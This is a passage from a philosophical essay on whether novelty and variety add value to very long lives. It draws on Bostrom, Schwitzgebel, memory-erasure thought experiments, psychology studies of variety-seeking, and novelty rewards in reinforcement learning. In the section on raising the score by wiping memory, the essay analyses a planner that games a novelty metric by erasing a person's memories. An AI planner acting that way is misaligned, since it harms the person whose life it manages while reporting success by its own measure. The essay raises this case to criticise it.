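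It is also unclear whether minds like ours could learn them. The standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, cannot settle the value of BB(748). Yudkowsky's version of the argument allows infinite time, which he concedes would require a universe like the ones in Egan's novels. With infinite time, one would eventually see every champion machine stop, but would never know for certain that it was the champion. The busy beaver problem shows that mathematics has no end, but not how much more of it anyone could learn or would want to learn.

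### When the great discoveries are over

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a "solved world" in which technology is so advanced that no practical task requires human effort. He expects *objective interestingness*, which depends on the importance of what happens and not on how interested anyone feels, to peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay extremely high for a decade or so, then fall far below its level in even the stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, notes that Bostrom explores ideas and hedges on several key questions without defending one central thesis, so the forecast is best read as a considered guess.

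Bostrom sees a similar decline within a single life. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, he tells his imaginary students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby's understanding can grow by a large fraction in a week, while an adult who learns just as much grows by a tiny percentage. He adds that operating at a much higher level may partly make up for this. Childhood is the high point of any life if value depends on the proportion by which someone's understanding grows, but later years may be better if it depends on the amount she learns.

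Yudkowsky could be right that there will always be something new to learn even if Bostrom is right that the great age of discovery will be brief. Suppose the first discovery has an importance of 1, the second ¼, the third 1/9, and the nth 1/n². The discoveries never end, but their combined importance never exceeds 1.65, and the first alone accounts for about 61 per cent of the total. The two views do conflict if Yudkowsky means that insights as deep as parity will keep arriving at a steady rate. Neither the busy beaver example nor Bostrom's forecast settles whether they will.

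Most combinations of ideas teach nothing beyond their parts, just as most ways of colouring a screen don't make a new game. This weakens an objection from some critics of the forecast, who argue that ideas can't run out because every new idea can combine with all the earlier ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, but these counts set only an upper limit on the supply of insights and are a poor guide to its size.

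Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about what people should do if important new things become scarce. According to *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether a life of a billion years would exhaust the possibilities of art. If it did, he suggests, we could adjust our standards of interest to notice ever finer differences. He compares a life without further growth to a kaleidoscope, which has fixed rules and limits but never stops producing new patterns. For Yudkowsky, a person who retrains herself to find slight variations fascinating has done to herself what Peer did. On this view, a kaleidoscope's patterns may be worth learning from for a while, but once someone understands how it works, further patterns teach them nothing new.

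Williams's worry still applies even if Bostrom is wrong about history, because a world full of important discoveries doesn't help someone who can't care about them. Interestingness could also decline in the world while each person still has plenty to learn. Most learning has always been of things already known to others. A child who discovers parity with a Rubik's Cube, for example, learns something new to her that mathematicians have known about for centuries.

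A commenter on *Complex Novelty* doubts that rediscovery would satisfy people who could copy an insight directly from one brain to another. He thinks working it out alone would feel like a pretence, so only insights new to everyone would count, and he doubts that nature has enough problems for a very large population. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* raises the same concern about astronomical numbers of people, though the writer of a 2024 review with the same title came away from those pages convinced mainly that he was confused. The commenter may be right about some people, but others happily solve crosswords even though the answers will be in tomorrow's paper. If what matters is that a person learns something she didn't know, her supply of new things depends on what she knows and remembers, regardless of how many others have already learned them.

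## Whether erasing memory makes an old experience new

If what counts as new to a person depends on what she remembers, forgetting can make old things new to her again. Many people wrongly believe that goldfish remember only the last thirty seconds. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a goldfish that does have such a memory, swimming around a ring-shaped pool and taking two minutes over each circuit. It passes the same reeds and stones every time, and it greets the same fish coming the other way as a stranger. Every circuit is exactly alike, down to the goldfish's thoughts. Schwitzgebel calls an endless life of this kind, which he first discussed in 2014, *goldfish-pool immortality*.

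An immortal person might repeat an experience without remembering it, even if no one deliberately erased the memory. A brain of fixed size has a finite number of distinguishable states, so in an endless life some of them must recur, along with whatever memories they include. Avoiding this would require a mind that never stops growing, as Yudkowsky proposes.

Forgetting might let someone enjoy old pursuits again. Gorman considers a person who takes up chess again a thousand years after she exhausted everything that interested her about it, and doubts that she would have forgotten the right things. People tend to remember the day they finished high school and forget what they did ten days later, so whatever fascinated her most about chess may be the last thing she forgets.

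### Three meanings of "new"

An experience can be new to someone in three senses. It may feel new, it may differ from everything she remembers, or it may differ from everything that has happened to her before. The first two depend only on what is in her mind at the time, while the third depends on her actual history, including the parts that have left no trace in her.

The three senses give different answers about the five lives below. A loop is the same evening repeated over and over. In the third life, the listener remembers every earlier evening but can't be bored by them. In the fifth, she also remembers them, but a device makes the evening feel new.

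| Life | Feels new? | Differs from what she remembers? | Differs from what has happened to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop she remembers | No | No | No |
| A loop she forgets | Yes | Yes | No |
| A loop with boredom switched off | No | No | No |
| A varied life she forgets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A loop with a false feeling of novelty | Yes | No | No |

Switching off boredom doesn't make anything new, even in the weakest sense. The evening feels familiar, and she doesn't mind.

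The forgotten loop and the forgotten varied life differ only in the last column. She could not tell at any moment which one she was living. If one is better than the other, part of her life's value lies in a history that her present mind doesn't contain.

### What each view implies

Suppose every evening in these lives is as enjoyable as the first, except in the remembered loop, where the person becomes bored. The main views about variety then imply these evaluations of very long lives.

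| Life | Additive hedonism | Bramble's rule | Saturation View | Learning view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop she remembers | Worth less as she gets bored | Only the first round of pleasure counts | Later rounds eventually add almost nothing, and boredom lowers the total | Worthless once she has learned its lessons |
| A loop she forgets | Every round counts in full | Only the first round counts | Later rounds eventually add almost nothing | Depends on how relearning counts |
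| A loop with boredom switched off | Every round counts in full | Only the first round counts | Later rounds eventually add almost nothing | Worthless once she has learned its lessons |
| A varied life she forgets | Every evening counts in full | Every new kind of pleasure counts | Has a much higher ceiling than a loop | Depends on how forgetting counts |
| A loop with a false feeling of novelty | Every round counts in full | Only the first round counts | Later rounds eventually add almost nothing | Worthless once she has learned its lessons |

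To an additive hedonist, the last four lives are equally good. The varied life is better under both Bramble's rule and the Saturation View, whether or not she remembers it, because its value depends on which experiences occurred. Under the Saturation View, though, a single person's loop would have to run for an extremely long time before the difference was noticeable.

The learning view is harder to apply. Suppose someone solves a Rubik's Cube six times, learning the same five lessons each time because her memory of them is wiped between solves. Someone else solves six different puzzles with five lessons each, and her memory is also wiped between puzzles. If every lesson counts whenever a person learns it, both lives score 30. If each forgotten lesson cancels one she learned, both score 5, because each person knows five lessons at the end. The varied life scores higher, 30 to 5, only if a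 lesson counts just the first time a person learns it, and applying that rule requires knowing her actual past. Yudkowsky wants lives to build on what came before, so he would presumably think both lives poor.

If a complete memory wipe ended one person's life and began another's, the next concert would count in full on Bramble's rule. *Forgetting in Immortality*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that people could instead lose only non-essential memories, enough to refresh pleasures that had grown tiresome, while staying connected to their past selves. They would survive to enjoy the refreshed pleasures, but on Bramble's rule those pleasures would still be repeats. The article also considers an objection about memories that a group shares. Someone who forgets a holiday to enjoy it again leaves her friends with nobody to share the memory of it, and immortal people might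 damage their common life in this way to keep their own lives enjoyable.

### A universe that repeats without trace

Schwitzgebel uses the goldfish in an argument about the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe is infinite, in which case it plausibly contains endless near-duplicates of everyone. To isolate the effect of repetition, he imagines a universe that begins with a Big Bang, collapses in a Big Crunch, and then repeats exactly the same history forever, with no trace of one run surviving into the next.

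In 1882, Friedrich Nietzsche asked how we would react to a demon who told us that we would live the same life innumerable times. As *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* points out, nobody could remember an earlier recurrence, because memory would work only within each one. The demon says that *you* will live again, but Schwitzgebel thinks it more accurate to say that someone exactly like you will.

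Let x be the value of a single run, and suppose it is good on balance. Schwitzgebel lists four simple options for what repetition does to the total:

| Option | One run | Two runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Value | x | x | x |
| Linear Value | x | 2x | Infinite |
| Diminishing Returns | x | More than x, less than 2x | Finite or infinite |
| Loss of Value | x | Less than x | Worse still, perhaps infinitely bad |

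People do prize things for being the only one of their kind, so the last option is less perverse than it may look. If there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, presumably no single one would be worth much. Schwitzgebel suspects this may only reflect our habit of thinking about what we would pay for scarce things. Gwen Bradford identifies another problem in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*. The idea that uniqueness makes a thing better in itself is in tension with the idea that we always have some reason to promote what is good. For example, it would be good to make a second Stradivarius as fine as the first, but then the first would no longer be unique.

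Equal Value has a defence that doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. A commenter on *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023), Schwitzgebel's blog version of the argument, mentions an idea like Unification, on which repeating a run adds nothing because there is no second run. Schwitzgebel sets this aside by supposing that each run has some unique tag.

His own argument returns to the goldfish in the pool. He says that if you stopped it and explained its situation, it would still want to go around again to see what was around the next bend. It would be right, because each stretch of the swim is good while it lasts. You would harm it by stopping it, whether after the first circuit or after a number of circuits too large to write down. If runs of the universe are like circuits of the pool, then both Equal Value and Loss of Value are false.

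That leaves Linear Value and Diminishing Returns. Schwitzgebel grants that there may be something special about the first time, and that later runs may take some of it away. He concludes that Diminishing Returns is correct as long as later runs take away less than they add. He then assumes that the value added by each run doesn't shrink towards zero, which makes the total infinite, and he hopes that we live in a universe that repeats.

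His assumption makes the total infinite, but a weaker one would too. As with the concerts, the total would still grow without limit if the nth run added x/n, even though those additions shrink towards zero.

Sinhababu (2024), in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, reads Nietzsche as recognising that endless recurrence would multiply the value of a life by infinity, which is closest to Linear Value. But if one life is worth 10 points each time it is lived and another is worth 20, endless repetition makes both totals infinite, so the better life no longer has a higher total.

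The goldfish argument works better for a single life than for a universe. A swimming goldfish wants to go on, and stopping it frustrates that want. When a universe has ended, nobody is left who wants it to start again. By Schwitzgebel's account, the inhabitants of the next run would be different people, so failing to create them would disappoint nobody. Someone who thinks it good to create happy people could still welcome the second run, but the goldfish argument gives her no extra reason to.

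Schwitzgebel's argument also leaves open whether a forgotten repeat is worth as much as something new. It compares another circuit with no more swimming, so it shows only that a forgotten repeat can be worth having, which even a firm believer in variety can accept. A test of her view would compare the small pool with a large one in which the goldfish met different reeds and strangers on every circuit, forgot them just as quickly, and enjoyed itself no more than in the small pool.

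### Raising the score by wiping memory

Which of the three senses of "new" a score uses affects how a planner can maximise it. If the score rewards the feeling of novelty, the planner can produce that feeling directly. If it rewards difference from what the person remembers, the planner can erase some of her memories.

Under the halving rule, six concerts in a row are worth only about 19.7 points. Suppose the planner counts earlier concerts by checking the listener's memory, and can wipe that memory between periods. After each wipe, the count returns to zero and the next concert is worth 10 points again. Six concerts with five wipes are therefore worth 60 points, the same as under the additive rule.

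Fewer memory wipes achieve most of this. The table gives the best plan for several numbers of wipes. Each wipe resets the counts for every activity.

| Number of wipes | Best plan for six periods | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two concerts, two conversations, two hikes | 40.5 |
| 1 | One of each activity, a wipe, then one of each again | 54 |
| 2 | A concert and a conversation, three times over, with a wipe after the first two pairs | 57 |
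| 5 | Six concerts, with a wipe after each of the first five | 60 |

If each memory wipe subtracts less than 1 point, the planner chooses six concerts. It would give up as many as 13.5 points for a single wipe, more than the best concert is worth. A planner in charge of someone else's life would have the same incentive to erase that person's memories, and by its own measure it would be filling their life with new experiences.

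Adding the counts to the state made the halving rule Markovian, but the rule works only if the counts stay accurate. If the planner scores what has actually happened, erasing the listener's memory adds no points. Six concerts are worth 19.7 points however often the listener forgets them, and the best plan is still two of each activity.

At the start, such a planner doesn't need a record. It can foresee that a plan contains six concerts and value the plan less for it, although nobody will remember them afterwards. If the planner's own memory is later wiped too, it can't tell whether the next concert would be the first or the sixth, so it has a reason to keep a diary, or to write out a timetable beforehand and follow it. The diary is only evidence of the past, so tearing out the pages about concerts wouldn't make the sixth concert worth any more.

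Keeping an accurate record gets harder as a life gets longer. Twenty binary digits are enough to count nearly 1,050,000 concerts, but measuring how much a new quartet differs from everything she has heard requires some description of all of it. No record of fixed size could hold all the new things in an endless life, so a being that valued novelty in the third sense would need a growing archive, even if its mind stayed the same size.

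### Repeats that nobody can detect

In one of Gorman's examples, a patient feels that she has nothing left to enjoy, and her therapist can help only by giving her a pill that erases part of her memory, so that she can enjoy old things again. She might think it futile to become good at chess again if she knows that she has already got everything out of it, and this feeling could stop her from enjoying the game. People differ about this, as they do about rereading. Gorman notes that some readers return to *Harry Potter* whenever it starts to fade from memory, while others don't see the point.

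A second pill could also erase her memory of ever having taken one. Her sense of futility would then disappear, though Gorman worries that she might not survive such a large break in her psychology. If she does survive, the second pill has cured the futility, provided it was only an unpleasant feeling. But the feeling may have been a response to something true about her life, which the pill would hide from her without changing.

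The experience requirement that Bramble defends seems to favour the cure, since an earlier game of chess that she can't remember has no effect on what tonight's game is like. But he also treats whether a pleasure is new to a life as a fact about experience, so someone can accept the requirement and still care about forgotten repeats.

It is more useful to ask her before she takes any pills whether she would choose the forgotten loop or the forgotten varied life. The two are equally enjoyable and involve the same wipes, and she will never find out which one she chose. An additive hedonist would say she has no reason to prefer either. Many people would probably choose the varied life, and they can't be trying to avoid boredom or gain lasting knowledge. They may just be following a habit, since variety has nearly always been useful to them. But they needn't be confused. People often care about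 things they will never learn of, such as whether a partner is faithful or a promise is kept after their death, and she can choose now with full knowledge of both lives.

Such a preference gives her a reason to choose one life over the other, but it doesn't follow that a forgotten repeat matters less to the person living through it. If a sharp stone scraped the goldfish at the same bend on every circuit, anyone who could remove it would have just as much reason to do so each time. There is a similar case for counting the goldfish's delight at the next bend in full each time. If variety adds separately to the value of a life, life in the small pool is still worth continuing, though life in the large one would be better.

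## What experiments show about boredom and the wish for variety

Much of the case for variety rests on imagined lives, such as the goldfish's circuits and Porky's centuries in the pigsty. Psychologists have studied the wish for variety in real choices, though mostly of snacks, songs and outings. Their findings depend on when they ask people about their enjoyment. *Predicted* enjoyment is how much people expect to like an experience, *experienced* enjoyment is how much they like it while it lasts, and *remembered* enjoyment is how much they think, looking back, that they liked it.

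People choose variety for different reasons. Someone may expect, correctly or not, to tire of her favourite. She may want to find out whether she likes something else, or want a varied week to look back on. Her choice is good evidence that she values variety itself only if reasons like these don't explain it.

### Choosing in advance

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson compared two ways of choosing snacks. His subjects each ate one snack on each of three days. Read and Loewenstein's *Diversification Bias* (1995) reports that 64 per cent of those who chose all three in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose one on each day.

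Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 economics and history classes. The students chose from six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips, and ate one at each of three weekly classes. The table gives results for four of the seven conditions, with percentages rounded.

| How the students chose | One kind of snack | Two kinds | Three kinds | Average number of kinds |
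|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a week, not knowing there would be more | 46% | 46% | 8% | 1.61 |
| One a week, knowing there would be three and seeing their earlier choices | 50% | 34% | 16% | 1.66 |
| All three in advance | 18% | 38% | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 17% | 38% | 46% | 2.29 |

The extra conditions tested whether people had a good reason to choose more variety in advance. If they were hedging because they didn't know which snack they liked, tasting all the snacks first should have reduced the variety they chose, but it didn't. If they wanted to learn about the snacks, promising them free samples right after they chose should have reduced the variety. The average with that promise was 2.14, not significantly lower than in the other advance conditions. If the weekly choosers wanted variety but lost track of what they had eaten, seeing their earlier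 choices should have increased the variety, but it made almost no difference.

Read and Loewenstein conclude that choosing in advance biases people toward variety, and they suggest two causes. In *time contraction*, people treat a week's gap as if it were much shorter, so they expect to be tired of a snack when they won't be. In *choice bracketing*, people treat choices made together as a package, and a mixture seems right for a package.

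Some of the evidence for time contraction comes from the order in which students arranged their snacks. Among students who picked two of one kind and one of another, 65 per cent of the advance choosers put the single snack in the middle, compared with 28 per cent of the weekly choosers. Random ordering would put it there a third of the time. The advance choosers apparently expected to need a break from their favourite. But someone who valued novelty for its own sake might choose the same order, since it makes each snack differ from the one before.

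In a second experiment, 122 graduate students imagined choosing three snacks at daily intervals and three at weekly intervals. Those who considered the daily snacks first chose an average of 2.32 kinds for the days and 1.90 for the weeks. Those who considered the weekly snacks first chose an average of 2.17 kinds for the weeks, apparently because nothing had drawn their attention to how long a week is. When 61 undergraduates chose real snacks, the weekly choices differed in the same direction (2.00 kinds for those who considered the daily snacks first, 2.29 for the others), but the difference was not statistically significant.

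To test choice bracketing, Read and Loewenstein offered candy bars to 38 trick-or-treaters at two neighbouring houses on Halloween. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each kind. Of the 25 who chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, 12 ended up with two different bars, about as many as if they had tossed a coin at each house. Every child took both bars home in the same bucket, so those who wanted a varied bucket had as much reason to mix the bars when choosing at two houses as when choosing at one.

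Of the 84 students who had chosen in advance and gave complete answers, 37 said in a later class that they would now prefer a different snack, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned. They couldn't actually swap, so they had nothing to gain or lose by saying this.

Read and Loewenstein judge each plan by what people want when the time comes to eat. A defender of variety could reject that standard and argue that people planning three weeks of snacks can consider them as a whole, while people choosing a single snack consider only that one. The experiment offers her little support, because students who knew about all three choices and could see their earlier ones on the form could also consider the whole, and half of them still picked the same snack three times. At most, this shows that people don't care much about variety in their snacks. Few philosophers have claimed that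 such variety makes a life better, and a person who values variety in projects and friendships need not value it in snacks.

The experiment also differs from ordinary shopping, because people who chose in advance had to commit to a snack for each day. Buying a mixture lets a shopper decide each morning which snack to eat, even if she ends up eating mostly her favourite.

### Repeats are less dull than people expect

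People also overestimate how quickly they will tire of things even when they have no choice to make. Read and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people ate a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. On the first day, they predicted that they would like both much less by the seventh. They ended up liking the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected.

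O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, found a similar error for more complicated experiences in seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first study, described in O'Brien (2026), *Bored?*, researchers waited outside a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum, where visitors could look at incubating chicks and learn about cloning. They randomly assigned visitors who were leaving either to predict how much they would enjoy going round again immediately or to actually go round again. Everyone rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

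Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* summarizes a study in which one group expected a second visit to be duller than the first, while another group made both visits and enjoyed them equally. Two more studies, one with a film and one with a video game, also found that people enjoyed the repeat more than others predicted, even where enjoyment fell.

Two further studies suggest that people make this error because they forget how much they missed the first time, rather than because they underestimate how pleasant familiarity is. The size of the error depended on how complex the experience was, and the amount of novelty people discovered in it partly explained the error. A visitor imagining a second tour can replay only what she noticed on the first, but a real second tour would also show her things she overlooked.

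So O'Brien's participants repeated an activity, but their experience was not exactly the same each time. A visitor who notices a hatching chick on her second tour is having a new experience, and probably learning something. The studies give people a good reason to reread books and revisit museums, but they don't show that anyone would enjoy an exact repeat as much as the original, let alone keep enjoying it that much forever.

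The studies do give a reason to distrust choices of novelty as evidence of what people value. In one of them, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then watch it again or see a new city. Chicago Booth reports that 92 per cent chose the new city, and that most were willing to give up some of their payment to avoid the repeat, about 12 per cent on average. O'Brien describes such people as paying to maximise their enjoyment in cases where the repeat would have been at least as enjoyable. If enjoyment was their aim, they made a mistake. Someone who paid simply because she wanted to see a new city would not have made one, but we can't tell from the choice alone which reason a person had.

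Staying away from an activity isn't a reliable sign of satiation either. Hagen and O'Brien (2025), in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, report five experiments in which a long gap could make people less ready to return to something they love, even though any satiation has had time to fade.

### Less enjoyable at the time, better in memory

More promising evidence comes from *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999), which found that people switch to things they like less to get variety, even though they enjoy them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. The researchers found no sign that an inferior song made the next good one sound better by contrast.

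*A Variety of Effects*, an unpublished draft by Brown and Feinberg (2004), describes the fifth of these experiments. Fifty-nine people rated 12 popular songs on a 100-point scale. Each then made 20 choices of a song to hear, ten from a set of three and ten from a set of six, and rated the chosen song again after hearing it. The larger sets added three songs that the listener was known to dislike. The researchers expected nobody to choose these, but people picked their favourite only 35.3 per cent of the time from six songs, compared with 49.9 per cent from three. They also got less enjoyment from the songs they heard when choosing from six.

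Ratner and colleagues reported that listeners did not become satiated with their top-ranked songs, which would rule out the simplest explanation for switching. But Brown and Feinberg re-analyzed the data with a statistical model that corrects for the fact that people rate only the songs they choose, and found that enjoyment did fall as a song was repeated. They also found that people were more likely to choose a song the more often they had already heard it. That would be surprising if people were switching to avoid repeats, though it may only reflect steady tastes.

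The study's most surprising result is that people rated the same song about 12 points higher when they had chosen it from six songs than from three. A larger choice might therefore lead people to pick worse songs but enjoy each one more. However, the 12-point estimate depends on the model's assumptions. "Variety" here also means the number of songs on offer, and people may enjoy a wide choice without valuing a varied sequence of songs.

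In three of Ratner and colleagues' studies, people enjoyed sequences made up only of favourites more at the time, but afterwards gave higher overall evaluations to varied sequences that included less-liked items. In *Which Is Better* (2001), people chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. They were more likely to mix the tracks if they chose both together, yet they most liked the sets with little variety.

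People expect to enjoy variety, but they often enjoy it less than they expected. It is harder to explain why they remember it favourably afterwards. An overall evaluation can express two different judgements. If someone means that she enjoyed the varied sequence more from song to song, her claim is inconsistent with her earlier ratings, and her memory is wrong, much as it is when people forget how long a painful episode lasted. If she means that the varied sequence was better as a whole, her claim is consistent with those ratings, because they only measured the parts. People who believe in organic unities and people who think memory is biased would both expect this result, so the experiment can't decide between them.

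An additive hedonist can also explain why people choose variety. Looking back is itself an experience, and a varied holiday may give someone years of pleasant memories even if a few of its afternoons are duller. If people choose variety for those memories, they value it as a means to pleasure.

### Satiation depends on what people recall

Jeff Galak, Joseph Redden and Justin Kruger found that people who had tired of something recovered when prompted to recall the variety of other things they had consumed. They published the work, a pilot study and two experiments, in 2009 as *Variety Amnesia*. The effect held for three classes of things. Without prompting, people tended not to think of this variety, which is the "amnesia" of the title. The finding conflicts with the formal models, in which satiation builds up with each repeat and fades with rest, regardless of what a person thinks about.

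The planner who wipes memories to make concerts fresh may therefore have a gentler option, which is to remind the listener of other music she has heard. The experiments tested only such reminders, though, not the effect of forgetting a repeated concert. Their result may mean that people tire less of a thing when their past seems varied, which would fit a wish for a varied history as well as a wish for fresh sensations. Thinking about other music may also just make the repeated song seem less recent, a simpler explanation that fits the result equally well.

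O'Brien's essay *Bored?* reports two more ways of slowing satiation without a rest. In one experiment people ate popcorn one piece at a time, some with their fingers and others with chopsticks, which they had never used for popcorn before. The chopstick group enjoyed the popcorn more in the first round but not in the second, so the advantage probably came from the novelty of the method.

In the other experiment, people received $25 and spent $5 a day for five days, in as nearly the same way each time as they could. Some bought a treat for themselves, such as a coffee, and others spent the money on someone else, for example by putting it in a café's tip jar. The givers' happiness faded more slowly. Both groups' spending was equally repetitive, so variety can't explain the difference. O'Brien thinks it comes from what the activity means to people. The experiment shows that some activities lose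 their appeal more slowly than others that are just as repetitive, but five days of self-reported happiness don't show that giving would stay enjoyable for years.

### The psychologically rich life

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues have argued that besides a happy life and a meaningful one, some people want a *psychologically rich* life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how they see the world. In a study published in 2020, they asked people in nine countries which of the three they would choose if they could have only one. Depending on the country, about 50 to 70 per cent chose the happy life, 14 to 39 per cent the meaningful life, and 7 to 17 per cent the psychologically rich life.

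They also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and what their lives would have been like without it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

The minority who chose the rich life apparently gave up happiness for it, so they can't have wanted richness merely as a means to happiness. However, the forced choice shows only what people put first. Someone who chose the happy life may also care a great deal about variety, or may have assumed that a happy life would be varied, since most people would not be happy in a monotonous one. The share of people who chose each life therefore doesn't measure how many people value variety.

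It is also unclear what the minority valued. A psychologically rich life combines variety, interest and changes of perspective, and someone might want the last two without caring how many kinds of experience produced them. On the learning view, that would be the right thing to want. To isolate variety, the researchers would have to offer two lives that were equally happy, meaningful and instructive, but one much more varied than the other.

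### What boredom is for

The leading theories of boredom agree that it has a function, but they connect it only loosely with repetition. Experiments on what boredom is for may therefore not explain why people dislike repetition.

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom signals the value of exploring. An action is worth something for its immediate results, and something more for what it teaches the agent about later choices. They write this as

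Q_VOI(s, a) = Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a),

where Q is the expected value of taking action a in state s, and VOI is the value of the information gained. VOI is usually too hard to compute exactly, so programs use approximations. A common one for repeated choices among fixed options is

VOI = √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the total number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i.

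Suppose someone has done one task 90 times and another 10 times. The formula adds a bonus of 0.32 to the value of the first and 0.96 to the value of the second. If she does the first task another 100 times, the bonuses become 0.24 and 1.03. Her incentive to switch grows as she repeats the first task, and Agrawal and colleagues identify this growing incentive with boredom. After she switches, the bonus for the second task shrinks and the incentive weakens, so their model agents move back and forth between tasks.

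They explain mental fatigue similarly, as a signal of the value of resting so that the brain can replay and learn from past experience. Both proposals are meant to explain why 14 hours of practice in a row work less well than an hour a day for two weeks, which ordinary learning models do not account for.

This theory uses the bonus as a proxy for uncertainty. A person who knew everything about both tasks would gain no information by switching, however often she had repeated the first. The theory therefore explains boredom without assuming that people value variety itself. People may also have come to want novelty for its own sake, but that is a separate dispute.

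Boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. *In search of boredom*, a 2023 review by Danckert and Elpidorou, describes a study in which people spent time alone with their thoughts, some in an empty room and others in a room with things they were not allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. The second group reported more boredom. In other studies, people left alone with their thoughts gave themselves electric shocks, although they had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid it. People the researchers had made bored did this more often than people they had made sad.

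One explanation of the shocks is that bored people seek any change of feeling, even an unpleasant one. Other experiments support this. People bored by a series of pleasant stimuli tended to choose unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant ones chose pleasant ones. Danckert and Elpidorou accept that the need for novelty is part of boredom but deny that it is all of it. Experimental art or a talk in an unknown language can be new and still boring. Regular family meals can be meaningful without being new, and people absorbed in a familiar skill aren't bored.

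They also think that boredom must signal more than the appeal of alternatives, since fatigue signals that too and is different from boredom. In their view, boredom signals that we have left a "Goldilocks" zone, in which our minds are as engaged as we want them to be. Too little meaning, trouble paying attention, or a task that is too demanding can push us out of it.

In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, Elpidorou compares the regulation of mental engagement with the control of body temperature. A thermostat needs a target range, a sensor, a way to compare the reading with the target, and a heater or cooler to correct the difference. He argues that boredom is part of a similar system, which also predicts problems and acts before they occur. He takes the unpleasant feeling to be only one component. This matters for proposals to abolish boredom, because a person might lose the feeling but keep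 the rest of the system, and still turn to something else when her engagement fell.

On this account, as on Russell's, the replayed concert would not bore a listener if it fully engaged them. An experiment that measures how bored people become with a repeated task provides evidence about their engagement, but does not show whether they would want variety if the task kept engaging them.

### An experiment without satiation

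None of these experiments tests whether people would still want variety without satiation. The snack and museum studies show that people often expect satiation that doesn't come, but someone who chooses variety for that reason is still trying to avoid satiation. The song studies measure what people enjoyed and chose without first telling them that their favourite song would stay as enjoyable as ever.

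A better experiment could use music that each participant already knows by heart, so that she would notice little new when hearing it again. She would listen to the same short piece every day for several weeks and rate it out of 100. The researchers would look for pieces that she keeps enjoying just as much. The yogurt study suggests that some things do stay equally enjoyable when repeated daily, at least over a week.

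She would then spend one fortnight hearing a single piece daily and another rotating through seven pieces that she enjoys just as much. Half the participants would start with the single piece and half with the rotation. Afterwards the researchers would show her all her ratings, so she would know whether she had tired of the single piece instead of having to predict it. Then she would choose which kind of fortnight to have next.

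If people were indifferent between a varied fortnight and a repetitive one, about half would choose each. Detecting a true preference of 60 to 40 with 80 per cent probability would take about 194 participants. But an even split could also mean that half strongly want variety and half strongly want repetition, so the researchers should also measure how much enjoyment people would give up for variety. They could offer each participant varied fortnights of pieces she rates 2, then 5, then 10 points lower than the single piece, and record the largest loss she accepts. Someone who cares only about enjoyment at the time should accept none. To test whether participants care about order as well as variety, the researchers could offer the seven pieces both in rotation and in pairs, with each piece on two consecutive days.

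The remaining explanation is memory, since she might accept less enjoyment to have a more interesting fortnight to look back on. Some sedatives used in minor medical procedures leave patients awake but with little memory of the time. Patients already due to have such a sedative could choose beforehand between hearing one favourite piece of music throughout and hearing several, and a nurse could ask during the procedure how much they were enjoying the music. Neither satiation nor the pleasures of memory would easily explain why a patient gave up some enjoyment for variety she didn't expect to remember.

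A participant who gives up some enjoyment for the sake of variety might still be following a habit, since variety is usually rewarding in ordinary life. The researchers could explain this to her and then ask whether she stands by her choice. A refusal to give up any enjoyment would also be hard to interpret, because someone can be content with one piece of music for a fortnight and still be appalled at the thought of repeating one evening forever.

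## Whether novelty can be defined for a machine without being gamed

A participant in a listening experiment can tell the researchers whether the seventh hearing of a piece brought her anything new. A machine needs a formula for that. Researchers in reinforcement learning have written many such formulas, usually for a practical reason. A program that earns a reward only at the exit of a maze may wander for so long without finding the exit that it never learns anything. The researchers therefore pay it a second, internal reward for meeting new things on the way:

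total reward = external reward + β × internal reward,

where β sets how much novelty counts.

Most of these researchers wanted better exploration and did not claim to explain why variety is good. But anyone who wanted to give a powerful agent a preference for novelty would probably start from their definitions, so it matters what a very capable agent would do if it pursued each of these rewards alone.

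### Rare states and even coverage

The simplest rule gives an agent a larger reward for states it has seldom visited. A common version gives 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, so the reward is 1 for the first visit, ½ for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. An agent that maximises this reward keeps returning to the states it has visited least, and eventually visits every state it can reach.

A related rule scores the whole pattern of visits. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the score is the entropy

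H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

which is highest when all the shares are equal. With four states the maximum is 2 bits, for a quarter of the time in each. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that such an agent settles into meeting everything equally often, and then stops learning.

Few people would want a life like that. If the four states are a concert, a conversation, a hike and a migraine, an agent that covers them evenly spends a quarter of its time with the migraine. An external reward could penalise the migraine, but the agent could still cycle through the other three in the same order for ever.

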